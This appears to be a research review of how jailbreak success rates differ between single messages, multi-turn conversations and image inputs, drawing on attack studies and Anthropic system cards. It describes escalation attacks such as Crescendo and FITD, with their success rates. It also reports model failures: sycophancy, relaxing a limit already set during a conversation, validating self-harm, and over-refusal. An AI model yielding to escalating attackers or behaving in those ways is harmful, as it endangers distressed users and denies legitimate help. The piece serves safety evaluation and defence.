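Zhang and colleagues also don't report a single-turn rate under the same controls, so their results can't show how much of the gap between formats remains. The results do show that a multi-turn rate of 70 or 80 percent can shrink to about 10 percent without any change in the model. With both controls, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3 percent of the behaviours against the older GPT-4o, so the results don't show that multi-turn attacks are weak in general.

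### How a judge can create a gap

A judge that made the same errors in both formats would distort both rates in a similar way. The bigger problem is a judge whose errors depend on the format. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as violations. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 10 percent in both formats and the judge catches 90 percent of violations. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable replies to single messages, the measured single-turn rate is 10.8 percent. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of acceptable replies in conversations, the multi-turn rate is 27 percent. The model would seem to be two and a half times worse in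 conversations, when only the judge had changed. (These figures are invented.)

Scoring could easily contribute to the gap. A direct request for something forbidden usually gets either a flat refusal or clear help, and both are easy to judge. By the end of an escalating conversation, the model may be discussing the general subject without giving the forbidden details, and judges disagree about whether such replies count as failures.

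Judges can disagree widely. On the older set of conversations mentioned above, *MultiBreak* reports a violation rate for GPT-4.1-mini of 1.9 percent with one judge and 55.2 percent with another. When people checked a sample of the judges' decisions, the false-positive rate of one judge, Llama Guard, ranged from zero on GPT-4.1-mini to 60 percent on a small DeepSeek model. These results don't prove that judges are harsher on conversations than on single messages, but they do mean that testers should check the judge separately in each format before trusting a difference between the two.

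### Escalation compared with repetition

If retries fully explained the gap, repeating a request should work about as well as escalating to it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn attacks. They tried each harmful request in three ways: asking directly, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, and placing it at the end of a conversation that began with safe, related topics. The repeated requests and the escalating conversations were similar in length.

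| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six percentage points, and escalation added another 35 to 59. This seems to be strong evidence that escalation itself matters, but there are two reasons for caution.

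Every repeated request came after the model's own refusals in the same chat, which may make another refusal more likely. Retrying in fresh chats would have been a tougher comparison, and the Llama 2 results above suggest that such retries can be quite effective.

If the judge in this experiment was too lenient, that could also account for much of escalation's advantage over repetition. The escalation method was a version of FITD, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8 to 17.6 percent when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

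A second experiment in the same review held the number of turns fixed and changed only the sequence of questions before the harmful request. These questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82 percent of the time with steadily more malicious questions, 46 percent with mild ones and 48 percent with random order. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 72, 48 and 66 percent.

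Mild questions worked exactly as well as escalation on two versions of Vicuna, an old model with little safety training, with success rates of 96 percent on one and 100 percent on the other. A long run of mild questions may therefore be enough against weakly defended models, while escalation adds something against better-defended ones. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with escalation contributing something beyond the length of the conversation history.

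*MultiBreak* gave each prompt only one attempt, so retries during the test can't explain the gap it found between single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims. Six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percent for the kinds of request where single-turn prompts succeeded least often.

Adaptation can't explain that result either, because the conversations follow fixed scripts. But the team built the benchmark by keeping conversations that had already worked against a group of models and discarding or rewriting the rest, which is also a kind of search for successful attacks, done before the test began. The single-turn prompts apparently weren't selected this way. The 44.8 percent also comes from the categories with the lowest single-turn rates, some of which may have been low partly by chance. The direction of the result is believable, but its size probably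 isn't a good estimate of how much conversation adds.

### Whether a longer history is enough

Conversation length alone seems to have little effect on capable models. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more constructive, includes a small test that placed one harmless exchange on the same subject before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0 percent of the requests on their own and for 89.5 percent after the harmless exchange. The test covered only a very short history, though.

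Results on multi-step tasks suggest the same thing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for eight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can use software tools. The models refused about as often when they worked over many steps as when they gave a single response. The average difference was 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four models refused more in the multi-step version, and four refused more in the single-response version. Nobody escalated or argued with the model in these tasks. The prompts and tools also differed between the two versions, so the comparison is only rough.

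Successful attacks often contain more history than they need. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the attacker's earliest messages from successful conversations and sent the rest unchanged in a new chat, where the model wrote new replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that achieved the same score. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, that run contained 51 percent of the attacker's messages on average. A second attack method gave similar results. More than half of two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

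The attack therefore still works with about half of the earlier conversation removed. But the attacker might not have found the later messages without seeing the replies to the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues stress that replaying an attack is different from discovering it. The estimate of how much earlier conversation the attack needs may be a little low, because each shorter version gives the model another chance to fail. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get a more reliable figure.

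### Whether adapting to the replies helps

Adapting to the model's replies probably matters as well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after seeing the model's previous reply, while the other three methods plan their messages in advance. With the tight budget and three judges, the two adaptive methods ranked highest on all four tested models. The five methods also differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between them. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another method's lowered its success rate substantially, and the way messages were written mattered more than the rules for retrying and restarting.

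*D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites a model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's automatic judge scores the attack's progress incorrectly. XTeaming's success rate against GPT-4o fell even when the defence rewrote only the first reply. This suggests that the attack doesn't work only by gradually weakening the model's refusals, since false feedback to the attacker would then make little difference.

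Benchmarks with fixed scripts are cheap to run and give every model the same test, but the scripts don't adapt to the model's replies, so their multi-turn failure rates may underestimate how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Live attackers do adapt, but then two models no longer get the same test.

### Why models might refuse less in conversations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a model might refuse a request sent by itself but comply with it in a conversation. All three could be partly true.

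#### Harmful intent spread over several messages

Each message in an escalating conversation may look acceptable by itself, so that no single one triggers a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal representations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of Llama 3 8B and a version of it with extra safety training. They first trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges, and it was more than 99 percent accurate on new examples.

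They then took five successful attacks and applied the classifier to the final harmful reply, keeping its wording fixed while varying how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier usually labelled less of the reply as harmful, and the biggest drop often came from adding one earlier exchange. When they replaced the whole history with a direct harmful request, the classifier labelled much more of the reply as harmful.

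This fits the idea that the conversation history leads the model to process a harmful reply as an ordinary one. But the sample is only five conversations with one model family, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting a difference other than harmfulness.

In a larger study, however, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined three small open models under three attack methods. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to distinguish using the models' internal representations as the conversations went on. Removing the history generally made them harder to distinguish. The models therefore don't seem to lose the information that a conversation is harmful during these attacks.

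That information was only weakly related to a second internal signal, which separated successful attacks from failed ones and was used as a proxy for refusal. So a model might represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. Husieva and Alvarez note that harm also becomes easier to detect simply because later messages tend to be more explicit.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply, using a classifier trained on single-turn examples. Husieva and Alvarez examined the attacker's messages, and their clearest signal came from examples of whole conversations. Information about harm could be present in a form that a detector trained on single messages tends to miss. But both studies mostly report correlations, and Husieva and Alvarez say theirs can't establish what causes an attack to succeed.

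#### Consistency with the model's earlier replies

People who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. A model might behave similarly, since it produces text that fits what came before, including any help it has already given.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Bullwinkel and colleagues hid the model's earlier replies from it but kept the user's messages. The classifier then labelled more of the final reply as harmful in some of the five conversations, as the explanation predicts, but hiding the replies made little difference in others.

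They also pasted each conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The internal results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. So it doesn't seem to matter much whether the model treats the earlier replies as its own, as long as the same text is there. However, Husieva and Alvarez found that pasting everything into one message generally made harmful conversations harder to tell from harmless ones. They measured how well the signal separated the conversations, not whether the model complied.

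A dialogue pasted into a single message is hard to use as an attack because someone has to write the model's side first. It is useful to testers because it separates the effect of the text from the effect of having a conversation. If pasted dialogues work as well as real ones across many models, some of the multi-turn gap is a gap between short and long messages, which a single-turn benchmark could measure.

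#### Safety training on single messages

Refusal training that relies mainly on single-message examples may not carry over to conversations. The best evidence concerns circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content (labelled RR in the earlier comparison with professional red teamers). Its developers report that it cut the success rate of new single-turn attacks to 3.8 percent on average. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated multi-turn attacks for ten harmful goals, the defence lowered the success rate only from 64.2 to 54.2 percent.

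The two figures come from different tests, and the automated judge in the second one didn't always agree with the researchers about what counted as a success. But the multi-turn test ran the same attack on the model with and without the defence, so a lenient judge alone can't easily explain why the defence works so well on single messages but does so little here. It's the most convincing of the three explanations, at least for this defence. Developers of newer models may already train them on conversations, which could explain why some models show a much smaller gap than others.

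### Real users can retry too

If retries caused the whole gap, it would be wrong to say that conversations weaken a model's refusals, but a single-turn score could still make the model look safer than it is. Chat products let people rephrase a question or open a new chat after a refusal, and the five-try failure rate applies to anyone who tries five times.

A first refusal seems to predict only part of what happens next. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examines conversations in which users follow up to clarify what they want. Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with harmfulness scores similar to those that began with partial help. A safer first reply still predicted a safer conversation overall, but testing it isn't a good substitute for testing the later replies.

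How much this reply to the objection helps depends on how persistent people are. The loose budget in *MT-JailBench* allows 50 messages, but few ordinary users are likely to send that many to get one forbidden answer. Ten is more realistic, and many people presumably give up after one refusal, so the single-try rate is the right one for them.

The best response depends on the cause of the gap. If retries are the main problem, developers could limit repeated attempts or look for them across a user's chats, and benchmark makers could publish success rates after one, five and ten tries at the same message. If escalation is the main problem, those measures would miss much of it, and both safety training and filters would need to consider the whole conversation.

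## Conversations without an attacker, and developers' own scores

Most of the tests described so far involve an attacker, but a conversation can also become dangerous when nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard. Someone might ask for diet tips and only gradually reveal that they barely eat, or complain about work for an hour before mentioning suicide.

A flat refusal can be a failure when a person in crisis asks for help, because they need a kind reply and a way to reach other people, whereas refusing an attacker's request for malware counts as a success. Testers therefore have to check for what a reply leaves out as well as for forbidden content. Attack success rates don't suit conversations without an attacker, so Anthropic reports how often its Claude models respond appropriately.

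A model can do well against attackers and still respond badly to distressed users. Anthropic's models were among the strongest in Cisco's attack tests, but they made many mistakes in Anthropic's own tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Why a good reply depends on the whole exchange

One example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety released with the model. In part of the suicide and self-harm testing, a user first shows a sign of distress, such as mentioning that they just lost a job. Later messages don't repeat the sign, but they could lead the model to give information about a possible method. Such a message might look ordinary and be fine to answer by itself, but the same answer could be dangerous after the earlier disclosure.

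Sonnet 5 detected the risky context about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but acted on it less consistently and more often gave details relevant to a method later in the conversation. This resembles Husieva and Alvarez's finding that a model can represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. A test that sent only the last message would miss the problem, because the reply would be wrong only in light of the earlier messages.

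Earlier messages can also make a later one less worrying, as when a question about overdoses follows ten messages about a nursing exam. A helpline number that is useful the first time may feel dismissive the fifth time, so a model that gives the same safe reply to every message isn't necessarily handling the conversation well.

### Anthropic's tests from December 2025

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests of how its models handle suicide and self-harm. It ran all three without a system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before a conversation starts.

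| Model | Single high-risk messages | Multi-turn conversations | Taking over an old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

For the single-turn test, Anthropic wrote three kinds of artificial messages: clearly concerning ones, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction. The percentages in the table cover only the clearly concerning messages. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 percent of the harmless messages, so it didn't get its high score by refusing everything.

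In the multi-turn test, Anthropic also looks at whether the model asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. The conversations vary in severity and urgency. A reply that withholds dangerous details but ignores the person's distress could probably pass the single-turn test and fail this one. So the difference of about 13 points between Opus 4.5's scores of 98.6 and 86 percent doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

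A conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose each reply is appropriate 98.6 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a single bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. The model would then pass an eleven-reply conversation about 86 percent of the time (0.986¹¹). Eleven replies is a plausible length, so in principle this could explain the whole gap for Opus 4.5.

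It works less well for the other two models. Opus 4.1 would need about 20 replies to fall to 56 percent, and Sonnet 4.5 about 19 to fall to 78 percent. The three models presumably had conversations of similar length, so the broader grading or the conversation itself probably explains some of the difference.

For the third test, Anthropic had a newer model pick up real conversations about mental health struggles partway through. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly. The newer model reads those replies as its own, which Anthropic says makes it harder to change direction.

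Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on this test than on the ordinary multi-turn test, as the consistency explanation in the previous section predicts. Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher, so there is no sign that bad earlier replies lowered its score. However, the two tests use different conversations, and people who press a feedback button may not be typical users. Anthropic also points out that the test measures recovery, not how often a conversation would go well from the start.

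Opus 4.5 was much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at recovering from sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. When Anthropic gave the models a broad set of older conversations to continue, Opus corrected course 10 percent of the time and Haiku 37 percent. Anthropic didn't limit the set to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. The company explains the gap by saying that it trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus.

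Opus 4.5 did much better when it took part in the conversation from the beginning. In an automated test with dozens of exchanges, one Claude model played the user and another graded the transcript. All three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions (lower is better). A model may therefore be good at preventing these problems in a conversation but still be bad at correcting them once they have started.

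### Results by topic in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report single-turn and multi-turn scores for more topics. This section mainly uses the June card for Sonnet 5, the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic announced an upgrade on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so even the September figures describe the previous version.

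The single-turn score is the share of harmful requests where the model didn't help with the harm. For the multi-turn score, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

According to Anthropic, the simulated user tries to steer the model gradually towards harm, so these tests include an attacker, unlike a conversation with a distressed person. The suicide and self-harm conversations probably come closest to such a conversation, since some include early signs of distress like the one described above.

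These are the results for Fable 5.1, first on the API and then on claude.ai. Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt on the API, which other companies use to build products, and with a near-final version of the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat product.

| Topic | API, single-turn | API, multi-turn | claude.ai, single-turn | claude.ai, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
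| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% | No score | 99.43% | No score |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show a similar pattern on the API. Both scored at least 98.8 percent on single-turn tests for the first three topics. In conversations, they scored 69 and 63 percent respectively on suicide and self-harm, 86 and 88 percent on child safety, and 91 percent each on elections.

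Anthropic grades each topic by its own rules and warns against comparing multi-turn scores across topics. Fable 5.1's lower score on suicide than on elections may therefore reflect a stricter test rather than worse responses. The drop from single-turn to multi-turn scores within a topic is also hard to interpret, for the same reasons as in the 2025 tests.

Still, extra chances to make a mistake can't easily explain a drop from 99.30 to 60 percent. If each reply failed independently at the single-turn rate, a conversation would need about 73 replies to produce that drop, and even more if failures cluster in a few difficult conversations, as they probably do. Either the model behaves worse in these conversations or the multi-turn test fails many replies that the single-turn test would accept, and probably both are true.

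In the failures Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. These statements appeared in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support. So a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that the model encouraged suicide or gave out methods in the other 40 percent of conversations. These are still mistakes, and someone in distress might well remember the sentence that agreed with their fears.

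Opus 5 had somewhat different problems. Its replies were often too long for someone who is struggling, and it speculated about diagnoses. It sometimes suggested milder physical discomfort as a substitute for self-harm, an approach that clinicians dispute.

Anthropic's experts read the conversations about disordered eating without scoring them. They found that Opus 5 often calculated calorie totals or body mass index to persuade people that they were eating too little. Experts on eating disorders advise against drawing attention to such numbers. A judge looking only for harmful intent or forbidden content could easily miss this, since the numbers were meant to help and are easy to find online.

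Reviewers of other topics found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Only a conversation can reveal these behaviors. Anthropic says neither was pervasive, but it lists keeping to a judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

### How much the system prompt helps

The system prompt made the largest difference in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It raised Fable 5.1's multi-turn score by 34 points, Sonnet 5's by 27 and Opus 5's by 21. Single-turn scores on this topic could hardly rise because they were already close to 100 percent. Across all 16 single-turn topics, the prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 94.67 to 99.53 percent.

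The prompt includes specific guidance on mental health. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic added instructions not to name methods, not to suggest techniques that involve physical discomfort, and to keep replies short where appropriate. For Fable 5.1, it added wording to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is.

Anthropic made these additions in response to problems it had seen in its own tests, and the published scores come from the same kind of test. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the scores may overstate the improvement for distress that shows up in ways the tests don't cover, so the 94 percent is probably a little optimistic.

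The prompt made no clear difference on elections, where the changes in score were within the margins of error. Fable 5.1 scored 90 percent without it and 88 percent with it, Opus 5 scored 91 percent both times, and Sonnet 5 fell from 91 to 87 percent.

In one case the prompt seems to have made responses worse. Sonnet 4.6 handled 92 percent of child safety conversations appropriately on the API but only 85 percent on claude.ai, a larger difference than sampling noise would usually produce. Anthropic doesn't explain this result, but notes that the prompt is sometimes more permissive towards fiction and creative writing. Sonnet 5 instead improved from 88 percent on the API to 96 percent on claude.ai.

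A prompt could also raise the scores just by making the model refuse more. There is a small sign of this, as Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of the harmless single messages on claude.ai and none on the API. That test can't show whether the model also became more evasive in the middle of a conversation.

Which score matters depends on the product. Claude.ai users get the system prompt and protections that neither set of scores includes, such as a classifier that scans for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis resources. Users of another company's app get whatever instructions and filters that company has added. If a companion app's developer gave no thought to users in distress, the app may perform closer to the 60 percent score than the 94 percent score. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards.

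### Whether the gap has narrowed

In the 2025 tests, the single-turn score on suicide and self-harm improved by only 1.4 points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, while the multi-turn score improved by 30. The gap between them shrank from about 41 points to 13.

The 2025 and 2026 results can't show whether Fable 5.1 handles these conversations worse than Opus 4.5 did. None of the newer models comes close to 86 percent without a system prompt, but the 2026 conversations or grading rules may be harder. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, and no model appears in both the 2025 results and these three system cards to allow a direct comparison.

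Comparisons within the 2026 cards are safer. These are the suicide and self-harm scores for seven models, roughly in order of release:

| Model | API, single-turn | API, multi-turn | claude.ai, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Mythos Preview | 99.60% | 70% (± 13) | Not available |
| Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
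| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Without the system prompt, the gap hasn't narrowed and may have widened, from about 26 points for Sonnet 4.6 to 39 for Fable 5.1, but the margins of error are too wide to be confident that it widened. A margin of 14 points suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 54 percent in a test that left those safeguards out. So two runs of what is essentially one model can differ by four points.

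On claude.ai the gap does seem to have narrowed, from about 18 points for Sonnet 4.6 to 6 for Fable 5.1. Most of the recent improvement for claude.ai users therefore seems to come from better instructions rather than a model that handles these conversations better by itself. The evidence is a bit shaky, though, because Fable 5's score on claude.ai is 96 percent in the Sonnet 5 card but 100 percent in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic's updates can change a score about as much as a new model does.

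Single-turn and multi-turn scores sometimes move in opposite directions. From Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1, the overall single-turn score on the API fell from 97.09 to 94.67 percent, while the multi-turn score on suicide and self-harm rose from 54 to 60 percent. Only the fall is well outside the margins of error. The changes also concern different topics, since the single-turn score fell mostly because of conversations about illegal drugs, in which the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

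Disordered eating allows a closer comparison because the single-turn score and the reviewers' findings cover the same topic. The single-turn score on the API fell from 97.88 percent for Mythos 5 to 95.69 percent for Fable 5.1, but reviewers who read the conversations saw improvement. When users described binge eating or purging, Fable 5.1 was less likely to volunteer personal figures such as daily calorie needs or to promise that it would always be available. It got worse in one respect: it more readily commented on people's health when they shared pictures of their bodies. Someone who saw only the single-turn score would conclude that the model had simply got worse on this topic.

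A single-turn score can also fail to show a large improvement when it's already near its maximum. From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the multi-turn score for child safety on claude.ai rose from 85 to 96 percent, well beyond the margins of error, while the single-turn score went from 99.96 to 99.89 percent.

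## What an image with no content does to refusal

Unlike a longer conversation, an image can be added without changing the text a model reads. The simplest test of image inputs is therefore to attach a blank white image to a typed request. If a model decides whether to refuse based only on what the request asks for, the image shouldn't make any difference.

Adding a blank image changes how readily many open models refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested 17 vision-language models from nine families. Five of the models let users switch reasoning on or off and were tested both ways, giving 22 settings in total. The blank image made the model clearly stricter in ten settings and clearly looser in seven. A text-only score can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is with images.

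### The requests and the judges

The requests come from *OR-Bench*, a public test of over-refusal. To build it, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into harmless requests that still sound risky. Three other models filtered out any rewrites that were still harmful. Zhang and colleagues used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones, such as a question about inventing a convincing online persona for a prank. The harmless ones come from an especially hard subset, which several leading models had wrongly refused. None of the requests mentions an image.

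Each model got every request in five forms: alone, with a blank white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of 20 everyday photographs, and with a long passage of neutral filler text. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, classified each reply as a refusal or not. It didn't grade how harmful the replies were, so a reply that doesn't refuse a harmful request isn't necessarily a violation.

The choice of judge seems to matter much less here than it did for multi-turn attacks. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the first on 95.3 percent of about 86,000 replies. Its labels showed a clear change in 18 settings, compared with 17 for the first judge. The 16 settings with a clear change under both judges all changed in the same direction.

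### Sensitivity and the refusal threshold

When an image changes how many harmful requests a model refuses, it may have changed the model's ability to recognise harm or only its threshold for refusing. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) use juries as an example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

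Applied to refusal, the theory treats a model as if it gave every request a suspicion score and refused those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. The refusal threshold (c) is measured from the midpoint between those averages. Both are in standard deviations.

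Nobody can observe the suspicion scores directly, but two refusal rates are enough to estimate both measures. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means the model tells the two groups apart better. A higher c means a request has to look more suspicious before the model refuses it.

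LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, a small research model, shows how this works:

| Input | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Text with blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

With the blank image, the model refused fewer than half as many harmful requests and fewer than a quarter as many harmless ones, while d′ hardly changed. So the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but its threshold for refusing is much higher. The threshold shift is −0.85 under Zhang and colleagues' convention, which reverses the sign of changes in c so that a positive number means a stricter model.

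The formulas assume that suspicion scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no decisions alone, and that if it's wrong, d′ can change just because the threshold moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second check that doesn't need the assumption. Within each set of requests, they compared how many the image switched from answered to refused with how many it switched the other way. In all 14 settings where the image clearly affected both harmful and harmless requests, the refusal rates for both moved in the same direction, as they would if the threshold had moved.

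### Stricter, looser and unchanged settings

These are the results for ten of the 22 settings:

| Setting | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% | +0.69 |
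| LLaVA-Mixed | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% | +0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6% | 42.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% | +0.03 (not clear) |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% | −0.29 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 12.9% | 2.4% | 77.1% | 60.7% | −0.64 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 43.6% | 20.2% | 93.9% | 69.6% | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% | 3.0% | 90.7% | 71.0% | −0.95 |

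A shift counts as clear if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. With 22 comparisons, about one could pass this test by chance, but 16 of the 17 clear shifts also pass a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-VL-32B, whose shift is tiny.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how far system prompts move the threshold in 13 models. Prompts that told a model to refuse unsafe requests and prompts that told it to answer directly produced thresholds 0.25 apart on average. The blank image moved the threshold by an average of 0.42, ignoring direction. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differ, but a blank image seems to move the threshold at least as much as some explicit instructions about when to refuse.

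Whether a text-only score overstates safety therefore depends on the model. With reasoning off, adding the blank image raised the share of harmful requests that MiMo-VL failed to refuse from 6.1 to 30.4 percent. For Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the image lowered that share from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. In the formula for the overall violation rate, the image term would probably be positive for MiMo-VL and negative for Kimi.

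For harmful requests, the blank image clearly raised refusal in eight of the 22 settings and lowered it in seven. Averaged over all 22, refusal fell only from 85.6 to 82.9 percent. This average alone could make blank images seem nearly harmless, because the increases partly offset the decreases.

The models that became stricter also refused more harmless requests. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose 34 points on harmless requests but only about 7 points on harmful ones, because it already refused most of those. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests would show the small improvement but not the much larger increase in over-refusal.

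A change in threshold explains only part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues count Pixtral-12B among the looser models, but it refused about as many harmless requests as before and only half as many harmful ones. Its d′ fell by 0.75, so it mainly became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Across all 22 settings, d′ clearly fell in eight, clearly rose in three and showed no clear change in eleven.

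Reasoning didn't reliably protect models either. Adding an image with no content made InternVL3.5-8B refuse slightly less with reasoning off and slightly more with it on. The image made GLM-4.6V-Flash refuse much less, but only with reasoning on.

### Photographs, small images and filler text

Zhang and colleagues tried other images to test whether the effect is specific to a white rectangle. A single fixed photograph produced nearly the same shifts, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings, and the 20 different photographs gave a correlation of 0.93. So attaching an unrelated holiday photo to a question probably causes about the same change as attaching a blank page.

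The size of the image didn't matter much. In 11 of the 12 settings where the team could test an image smaller than the standard one, the smaller image produced at least 77 percent of the standard image's shift. Larger images and sets of four small ones sometimes had a stronger effect, but they never reversed the direction of the shift.

An image also makes the input longer, and length alone might affect refusal. Models convert images into tokens, so to test this, the team replaced the image with neutral filler text that had the same number of tokens. They have results for 15 of the 17 settings with a clear shift. In nine of these, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in another two it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other four, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more.

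Gemma-3-12B is one of those four, so its +0.69 may have little to do with images. The evidence that the presence of an image matters, rather than extra length, covers 11 settings, which is still a majority of those tested but fewer than the headline figure of 17.

If a model complies more often when a harmful picture comes with the request, some of the increase might have happened with any picture. Testers need to compare the results with those for a blank image to know how much the harmful content added.

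### Where the image affects the decision

Zhang and colleagues ran several internal tests to see whether a blank image changes how the model understands a request or what the model does after understanding it. The results mostly support the second explanation.

These language models process input from left to right, so an image that comes after the request can't change how the model processed the request's words. The image came after the request in 19 of the 22 settings, and the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those 19. The image must therefore be able to act between the end of the request and the reply.

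The team then kept the image in the input but blocked all later tokens from attending to it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had raised refusals from 46 to 82 of 100 harmless requests, and the block lowered them to 55. In MiMo-VL, the image had lowered refusal of harmful requests from 93.9 to 67.9 percent, and the block raised it to 96.0 percent. The block also partly reversed the image's effect in both LLaVA models. In a fifth model, Kimi-VL, the result was inconclusive.

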